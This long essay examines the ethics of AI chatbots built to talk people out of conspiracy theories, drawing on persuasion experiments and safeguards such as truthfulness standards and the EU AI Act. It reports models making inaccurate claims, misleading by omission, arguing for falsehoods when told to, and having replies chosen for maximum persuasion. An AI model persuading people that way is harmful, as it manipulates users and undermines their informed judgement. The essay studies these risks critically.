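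Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically by keeping quiet. David withholds his reasons because he distrusts her capacity to engage with them, and he assumes he knows better than she does whether she can cope with them. Galley argues that we should normally attribute a belief like hers to a mistake in reasoning rather than an inability to reason. The argument also counts against a psychologist who thinks facts won't change conspiracy believers' minds and looks for other ways to manage them.

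This is a good reply to the claim that correction is always insulting, but it does not mean David must argue with every stranger. If he says nothing because Rebecca is busy, he has not insulted her. Galley also allows exceptions.

Galley replies that the paternalism in Tsai's examples comes from factors outside the giving of reasons. That may be true of Peter, whose arguments carry weight partly because he is Claire's father. But a debunker also has to give reasons in some setting, which can itself be disrespectful. Galley accepts that persuasion can have an "authoritative air" when the persuader expects the other person to see the point and leaves them no room to argue back. Participants in the 2024 dialogues could argue back but could not change the model's conclusion.

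### Defending epistemic paternalism

Some philosophers accept that a practice is paternalistic and defend it anyway. In a 1991 article, Alvin Goldman pointed out that courts keep some evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors may give it too much weight. He argued that this can be justified if it leads to more accurate verdicts. The debunking dialogues are milder, since participants could look up whatever they liked afterwards. But the participants lacked the protections of a trial, where the rules of evidence are public and lawyers for both sides can argue about how the judge applies them.

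Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argued in a 2013 book that people overestimate how reliable their own thinking is, so those who most need help are unlikely to look for it. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a debunking website that people visit by choice. Ahlstrom-Vij defends interference only when there is good evidence that it will leave people with better beliefs and when it does not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones. The experiments provide much of that evidence for false theories, but not for true ones.

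People who correct others can also be overconfident. Joshi argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that epistemic paternalism is justified only if the corrector is unusually well placed to judge what someone should believe, because that depends on all the person's evidence, and pieces of evidence can interact in complex ways. Correcting one belief may therefore affect others the corrector hasn't considered. In the 2024 study, belief also fell in conspiracy theories that the model had not discussed. This is welcome if those theories are false. But a person who concludes that official accounts are generally right may be slower to suspect a real cover-up, and we can't tell from the spillover figures whether that happened.

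A defender of paternalism might also accept some dishonesty for the sake of true beliefs. McKenna discusses the philosopher Stephen John, who thinks that climate scientists may sometimes give a falsely precise estimate if policymakers would ignore a more honest one. McKenna allows that this may be right when the stakes are as high as with climate change, but doubts that it holds more generally. People reject science partly because they suspect dishonesty, so a communicator who is caught distorting the truth can make this worse. McKenna also objects to treating the public as "simple repositories for true beliefs." Misleading conspiracy believers is especially risky because they already suspect that powerful people secretly manage public opinion.

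### Who decides what is false

These defences depend on the corrector knowing which beliefs are false, and official bodies sometimes disagree. In 1964, the Warren Commission concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone in killing President Kennedy. In 1979, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that there had probably been a conspiracy, relying largely on a sound recording that a scientific panel later discredited. The evidence favours a lone gunman, but chatbot designers relying on the latest official inquiry in 1979 would have concluded that there was probably a conspiracy.

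Philosophers disagree about whether a theory is suspect simply because it is a conspiracy theory. Particularists say we must judge each one on its evidence. Charles Pigden, an early defender of this view, pointed out that history is full of conspiracies, from the murder of Julius Caesar to Watergate. Even the accepted account of 9/11 is that members of al-Qaeda plotted in secret. A rule against believing in conspiracies would require us to reject much of what historians know, and would benefit conspirators. M R. X. Dentith likewise argues that we should investigate conspiracy theories rather than dismiss them because of the label.

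Generalists think there is something wrong with conspiracy theories as a class. Quassim Cassam, for example, reserves the term for speculative, amateurish theories that contradict the accepted account, and argues that they work as political propaganda and are unlikely to be true. He accepts that Watergate happened, so part of the dispute is about what "conspiracy theory" means. The practical disagreement is over how to treat a theory one hasn't yet examined.

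Generalists can point out that most of the theories people named in these experiments seem to have been false. Nobody has time to investigate every theory, so it is reasonable to start sceptical. A doctor likewise presumes that a headache is not a brain tumour, but orders a scan if the symptoms point to one. The debunking instruction made no such allowance for evidence, since it required the model to argue even against MK-Ultra, which was real. Generalists have as much reason to object to this as particularists, because a presumption is only useful if evidence can overturn it.

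Even with better evidence, people may not agree on who should decide. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper on persuasive AI, McKenna imagines public health officials using chatbots to promote a new vaccine that has passed every regulatory check. People who doubt the vaccine will think the chatbots are promoting something false, and may campaign against the chatbots. Under a rule that allows AI persuasion only for true claims, people would therefore still argue about which claims are true. McKenna also worries that only a few companies can afford to build such systems, which gives them great power over which arguments the public hears, even if they mean well.

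These worries don't show that correcting people is always wrong, but they give debunkers a reason to publish a list of the theories they oppose, with the evidence against each, and to let outsiders challenge the list.

### Governments and platforms as debunkers

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, two legal scholars, made a more drastic proposal in 2009. They thought that many conspiracy believers hear mostly from one another, and suggested what they called cognitive infiltration. Government agents or their allies would join online forums, social networks or in-person meetings, openly or anonymously, and raise doubts about a theory's facts and logic. They recognised that believers might ignore agents who identified themselves, and that anonymous agents could do damage if discovered. They had false and harmful theories in mind, and assumed the government had good motives.

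Critics, among them the philosopher Kurtis Hagen, rejected the proposal. Many conspiracy theories describe something very close to secret agents sent to change what citizens think, so if the agents were discovered, believers would have real evidence. The proposal also assumes that the government has good motives, which is doubtful. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, the FBI's COINTELPRO programme secretly infiltrated and disrupted civil rights and anti-war groups. And many conspiracy theories are about the government, so it would be judging accusations against itself.

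The debunking dialogues raise doubts in much the same way, but participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had no power over their lives. A government or platform could hide that its chatbot is an AI, and could have power over the people using it. If a police force ran a chatbot that argued with people who suspected the force of covering up a death in custody, the force would have an obvious interest in the outcome, even if the chatbot's evidence were accurate. An independent body should run such a service, and even a platform with no stake in the theory should not disguise its chatbot as another user.

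*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that paternalism by the state has an advantage over paternalism between individuals, because general laws do not single people out and so carry less stigma. A public fact sheet about a conspiracy theory shares this advantage, but a tailored dialogue does not, since the chatbot tells one person that their own reasons are bad. The dialogue is much more effective, though, as the comparison with a fact sheet after the Trump shooting showed.

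### A chatbot that asks questions

A chatbot could also try to avoid disrespect by asking questions instead of giving answers. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. It was based on street epistemology, a way of talking to people about how they formed a belief and how reliable their methods are.

In April 2024, they asked 2,036 American adults how far they agreed with seven conspiracy theories, from 0 to 10. One was that somebody had murdered Jeffrey Epstein to protect his criminal network. The researchers then selected a theory that the person had rated 6 or higher, and randomly assigned people to one of three tasks:

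- talking about the theory with Chip, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4
- writing down their reservations about it
- writing down their reasons for believing it

A fourth group wrote down their reservations about an ordinary food belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. The main analysis covered 1,236 people.

Chip was instructed to be curious and humble, to avoid praising or evaluating answers, and to avoid "a paternalistic vibe." It asked people how they came to hold the belief, whether it mattered to them, what reservations they had, and how they would respond to evidence against it. It then summarised the conversation and asked whether the summary was right. Participants had read beforehand that Chip would ask questions and would not state facts or opinions.

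Agreement fell significantly in all four groups, and the groups did not differ significantly from one another. Meyer and colleagues show the size of the fall only in a chart. Their regression results suggest that agreement fell by very roughly half a point out of 10 after participants talked to Chip, though this estimate depends on how they coded age and education. That would be about 5 points on a 100-point scale, less than half the fall in either of the 2024 debunking experiments.

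Even this small fall may not be entirely due to the questions. The experiment had no control condition to allow for the usual drift in repeated ratings. Chip also did no better than a text box in which people listed their thoughts. The researchers remeasured agreement only immediately after the task, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

People who tended to see conspiracies everywhere showed no significant change, and Meyer and colleagues warn that reflection might even strengthen their beliefs. Debunking seems to work better for this group, since in a 2024 study it lowered belief even among people who endorsed nearly every theory on the questionnaire.

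Meyer and colleagues say that their method respects autonomy and avoids manipulation. One advantage is that people do their own reasoning and don't have to trust claims they can't check. Another is that the questions can bring out experiences a rebuttal would miss. One participant, who thought regulators were hiding natural cures, told Chip about losing trust in health care after a doctor prescribed a medicine that would have been fatal without a second opinion.

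But the questions were not neutral, because Chip was instructed to guide people towards contradictions in their beliefs and to challenge their assumptions. None of the steps involved looking for support for a belief that the person had overlooked. Marshall counts encouraging reflection as persuasion when the aim is to change someone's beliefs, and by that standard Chip was persuading people. Chip was gentler than the debunking model, but people could less easily see where it was leading them, because someone who is asked a series of polite questions, rather than given a rebuttal, may think that the AI has no view.

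The method also seems to work no better on false beliefs than on true ones. People who wrote about their reservations lost about as much confidence in ordinary food beliefs as in conspiracy theories, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to weaken true beliefs. Almost anyone can think of a reservation about almost anything, whereas a person who gives up a theory because an accurate fact contradicts it has a reason that depends on the truth.

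Asking questions can also mean withholding help. One participant told Chip that undeniable proof would change their mind about Epstein's death, but Chip could not discuss the evidence. Someone who knows the last train has left and only asks a traveller how sure she is of the timetable shows her no more respect than someone who tells her the train has gone. The best debunking dialogue would probably start with questions like Chip's and then offer evidence to people who want it.

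### When correction is respectful

Tsai, Davis, Marshall and Galley disagree about why correcting someone can be disrespectful, but their arguments support similar conditions for avoiding disrespect. The table applies these conditions to the two kinds of chatbot.

| Condition | Debunking dialogues (2024) | Questioning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The corrector has good grounds for thinking this particular belief false | Usually, but the model argued against true theories too | Usually, but it raised doubts without examining the evidence |
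| The person can first explain what they believe and why | Yes | Yes |
| The corrector shares the evidence that bears on the belief | Mostly, though the model could leave out awkward facts | No |
| A good answer from the person can change the corrector's conclusion | No, though the model conceded some points | No, it stated no conclusion and its questions aimed at doubt |
| The person can accept or refuse the attempt to change their mind | Partly, since they could quit but did not know the aim | Partly, for the same reason |

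The debunking dialogues met enough of these conditions that it would be unfair to call them contemptuous. They engaged seriously with participants' reasons and treated participants as people whose minds evidence could change. They most clearly failed the fourth condition, because participants were expected to reconsider their views while the model's conclusion was fixed.

The researchers could have avoided this failure. Their later model, which they instructed to inform people instead of persuading them, lowered belief about as much as the earlier one. If that model also confirms when a theory is true, and people know beforehand that it may challenge them, believers will have little reason to call the correction disrespectful.

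People who believe a conspiracy theory may still dislike being corrected, and some will refuse to talk. A debunker should normally accept that refusal, because someone who keeps believing that NASA faked the moon landings harms almost nobody. The case for speaking anyway is stronger when the belief endangers others, as when a man plans to confront a family whose child's murder he thinks was staged. His friends should tell him he is wrong even if he doesn't want to hear it. They would be doing so mainly for the family's good rather than his, but they should still give him their real reasons and listen to his answer.

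## What the tests show when the persuader is far more capable

A friend who talks a man out of confronting a bereaved family is probably about as persuasive as he is, but a company that runs a current language model has much more persuasive power than the people its model talks to. The 2024 dialogues used GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, and researchers have tested some of those newer models against professional debaters and fundraisers.

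### Models against debaters, canvassers and campaign adverts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold typed conversations with a model or a human, without telling them which. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of about 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted agreement compared with a non-political chat.

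| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
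| AI models | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to be statistically significant. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

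The models lost their lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, which cut the lead from 4.1 points to zero. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The models' advantage over experts therefore seems to come mostly from writing more and writing faster, and less from any special insight into people.

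In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than signing up for a monthly donation, and typing probably didn't suit the canvassers. Still, the result shows that the models' advantage extends beyond opinion ratings.

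The effects faded, however. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

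In other political experiments, the effects faded similarly within a month, so the effect that lasted two months in the 2024 conspiracy experiment is not typical of AI persuasion. This may be because people keep hearing arguments from both sides about taxes and immigration, but most rarely hear new ones about the moon landing.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. The 2,306 participants in the American experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition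 voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained after a month (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

The American effects look small, but Waldron describes the larger one as roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with adverts in one experiment. A short campaign video raised support for letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average. The doses were unequal, since the video lasted a minute at most and the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words, but the comparison is still useful to a campaign deciding what to pay for.

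### What raises persuasiveness and what it does to accuracy

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and a partly different team ran experiments with 19 models. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Accuracy of the model's claims |
|---|---|---|
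| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Higher in larger open models, mixed in commercial ones |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | Accurate share fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Selecting the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 | Accurate share fell by 2.2 points |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant | Accurate share rose by 4.9 points |
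| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | In the newer GPT-4o, 62% accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | Not reported |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop, so someone can run a strong persuader without relying on a large company or being restricted by its safeguards.

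The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of all these methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. Conversations in these conditions contained about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across the experiments. By a rough calculation, each conversation contained more than three times as many accurate claims as average and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

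The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large open model to fabricate information in one condition, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims was not linked to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both this project and the election experiments, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them (Waldron's article).

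If he is right, persuasiveness and accuracy conflict only when someone pushes a model to make more claims than it has facts to support. The larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the two can improve together. But a developer who rewards a model only for changing minds has no reason to avoid pushing it that far.

These findings seem to conflict with the later conspiracy experiments, in which shorter replies worked as well and the number of specific facts made no difference. The difference in topics may explain the conflict. A conspiracy theory often depends on one or two pieces of evidence, so a single good rebuttal can produce most of the change in belief. An opinion about the minimum wage usually depends on many considerations, such as prices, jobs and fairness, and each new claim may affect one of them. No experiment has compared the two kinds of belief directly.

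### The five tests with a stronger persuader

A stronger model can give people more evidence than they can check. In the debater experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants were very poor at noticing the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Participants also felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

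Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more, but they cannot tell from their data which ones apply. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without assessing the reasons in it. A debunker who wants people to assess the arguments can make this easier by having the model write less. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, it made about 12 claims per conversation and kept more than two-thirds of its effect.

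The second test is whether the method would also work for falsehoods, and the outcome depends more on how people constrain the model than on how capable it is. In an earlier experiment, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In the election experiments, however, the models made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. In the debater experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. So instructing a model to be accurate is useful, but someone has to check whether it follows the instruction.

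Disclosure informs people but does not necessarily protect them. Lin's participants knew that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, and it still shifted their views. Similarly, announcing a debunking dialogue's aim did not detectably weaken it. But as models improve, people deciding whether to start such a conversation also need to know how likely the AI is to succeed, which a label reading only "this AI will try to persuade you" leaves out. In the debater experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human.

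Stronger models also make it harder to tell whether an argument addresses a person's reasons or exploits their traits. In the *Levers* experiments, giving a model information about a person never increased persuasion by more than one point, whether the information was demographic or included the person's own account of their view. That is reassuring about crude profiles, but the system that selected the most persuasive reply is more troubling, because it used everything the person had written so far to predict which reply would have the most effect. Suppose a woman writes that she distrusts the moon landing photographs because "they always lie to people like us". The system might pick a reply because it explains the photographs, or because people who write that way tend to give in to it. Nobody can tell the reason from the reply alone, and the system's designers may not know it either.

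Even if nobody gives the system a profile of the user, researchers could test whether it exploits personal traits by giving it the same objection in the words of a confident engineer and of a lonely teenager. There would be little wrong with giving the teenager the same facts in a simpler explanation. But if the teenager received more warmth and less evidence, the system would be exploiting a trait.

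The fifth test is whether correcting someone is disrespectful. A model that knows far more than the person about a subject has a better claim to correct them, as a pharmacist does when a customer misreads a label. But a widely used model can give the same wrong correction to millions of people in the same week, whereas a pharmacist's mistake misleads one customer. In February 2020, the US Surgeon General said that masks did not protect the general public from the coronavirus, but in early April American health officials began to recommend face coverings. A highly persuasive chatbot that argued for the February advice would have talked people out of a belief that officials adopted five weeks later.

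The right to argue back also protects people less against a stronger opponent. World champion debaters could not match the models, so an ordinary person who is right may well lose the argument. Because people can't reliably check a model that has been told to win, developers have to design the model to be ready to concede.

### Two conclusions people draw

The hopeful conclusion is that a stronger persuader that tells the truth will improve what people believe, because people follow good evidence. Much of the research supports that premise. Models persuade mainly by giving information, and in the election experiments they became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that political advocacy is often selective or misleading already, so an accurate chatbot could leave people better informed than whatever it replaced.

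The election experiments also show the weakness of the hopeful conclusion. Most of the claims on both sides were accurate, yet voters moved towards Harris or Trump depending on which chatbot the researchers had randomly assigned them. Voters in both groups may have learned something true, but an undecided voter who hears only one side's facts has a lopsided picture, and a stronger persuader can make it more lopsided. As Rand told Waldron, "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." The hopeful conclusion therefore needs a stricter definition of "truthful" that covers what the model leaves out.

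The hopeful conclusion also needs evidence that nobody has yet collected. Most of the political experiments concerned policies and candidates, and a preference for a candidate isn't true or false in the way a claim about a moon landing is. These experiments show how far models can move people, but not whether a more capable model has a larger truth advantage. To test that, researchers could give a series of increasingly capable models the same instruction to be accurate, and assign each one true and false conclusions to defend. If the hopeful conclusion is right, the gap in persuasiveness between true and false conclusions should widen as models become more capable, because there is more good evidence for a true conclusion and a stronger model will find more of it. The gap should stay the same or shrink if stronger models are simply better at misleading people with accurate statements.

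One worry is that AI can persuade people whether or not its claims are true, so one benign use does not justify others. The first part of this worry has good support. In the debater experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When researchers allowed models to lie, the models promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they debunked them.

A record of accurate answers can even make people more likely to believe later falsehoods. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students talked to a model that argued for the correct answer to four questions in a row, and saw after each one that it had been right. When the model then argued for a wrong answer, their confidence moved 46 points towards that answer. Only 24 students were in this group, but the effect was as large as the average for everyone whose model had that record,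 whether its last answer was right or wrong. In a later experiment, people relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% of the time against 65%), and a good record increased reliance on the AI more than on humans. A debunking service that is accurate for years will therefore earn trust that its next owner could misuse.

Persuasiveness still depends partly on truth, though. Telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive about politics, and requiring accuracy weakened the case for conspiracy theories much more than the case against them. Falsehoods seem to have no persuasive advantage of their own, but they let a persuader keep arguing when the true evidence runs out.

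A fair debunking dialogue supports the use of other dialogues that are just as accurate, open and ready to concede. It doesn't support a campaign that uses the same technology without meeting those conditions. Anaesthetic drugs are a similar case. They can kill, but nobody concludes that operations are wrong. We allow the drugs under conditions such as training, records and consent, and a successful operation tells us nothing about what happens without them. The worried conclusion that the result "licenses nothing" is right about what we can't infer from a large effect, but it goes too far if it means that no use of a persuasive model can be legitimate.

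### Which safeguards serve which test

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. The standard applies to what a system says, so no one has to prove that it intended to deceive. Evans and colleagues suggest that institutions could test systems against this standard before release and judge complaints afterwards.

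The 2024 debunking model would probably have passed the test about falsehoods, judging by its fact-check. The most persuasive configurations in the *Levers* experiments would have failed, because nearly a third of their claims were inaccurate. But a system can avoid every negligent falsehood and still mislead people with true statements. As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues suggest that people could ask a truthful system whether a few hours of research on the subject would change their minds. This only works if people think to ask, and someone who feels well informed has little reason to.

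AI developers have written their own rules on persuasion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, requires the model to influence beliefs only through legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only where they are accurate and relevant, and it treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. These rules support the tests about evidence and disclosure. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document, forbids steering users in pursuit of an agenda, and counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as ways of steering. These provisions cover how a model chooses its arguments, including omissions that a truthfulness standard can miss.

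It is less clear how far such rules bind a model when a customer asks it to persuade. Anthropic's constitution does not count a persuasive essay as a lie if the user requested it, which is sensible because the user knows what they asked for. But the people who read the essay or talk to the chatbot may not know that the model was asked to persuade. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, commercial models from four companies complied with instructions to argue for the assigned political position in every conversation.

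AI companies disagree about how seriously to treat persuasion as a danger in itself. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for models and users. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting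 vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation.

Article 5's main ban supports the tests about evidence and disclosure, and its clause on vulnerabilities supports the test about how a persuader chooses arguments. Both are hard to violate. A chatbot that used invented evidence to persuade a patient to refuse cancer treatment might well break the law. One that left people with a false belief about the moon landing almost certainly would not, because no harmful decision follows. One that exploited a veteran's loyalty almost certainly wouldn't either, since military service isn't among the vulnerabilities the clause covers. The European Commission's guidelines also leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. Article 5 protects against the worst cases, and a persuader who complies with it may still have wronged someone.

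Outside audits could serve several of the tests at once, because an auditor can examine what a model does as well as what its developer promises. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows both what outsiders can do and how an audit could mislead. GPT-4.1 was the second most persuasive of the four models when simply instructed to persuade, but the least persuasive when instructed to use information. An auditor who tried only the second instruction would have underestimated how persuasive the model could be.

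Vargiu and Nai argue that regulation should cover how companies train and optimise persuasive systems, not only what the systems say. They want companies to disclose their training objectives. Auditors would need this information to apply the test of how a model chooses its arguments.

Auditors would also need transcripts, which are risky to release. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most of the conversations from its persuasion experiments, because they contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The *Levers* researchers had used their own conversations to do that. A sensible compromise is to let a few vetted auditors read the transcripts. They should check the claims against independent sources before judging the model's case, since people who only read a fluent argument are poor at noticing what is false in it.

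None of these safeguards directly addresses the fifth test, whether anyone should be correcting this person at all. A company can follow every rule on accuracy and disclosure and still decide alone which beliefs its chatbot will try to change. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. An audit could at least measure whether a debunking model responds to the quality of evidence, by comparing how often it concedes when people defend a true theory with good evidence and with weak evidence.
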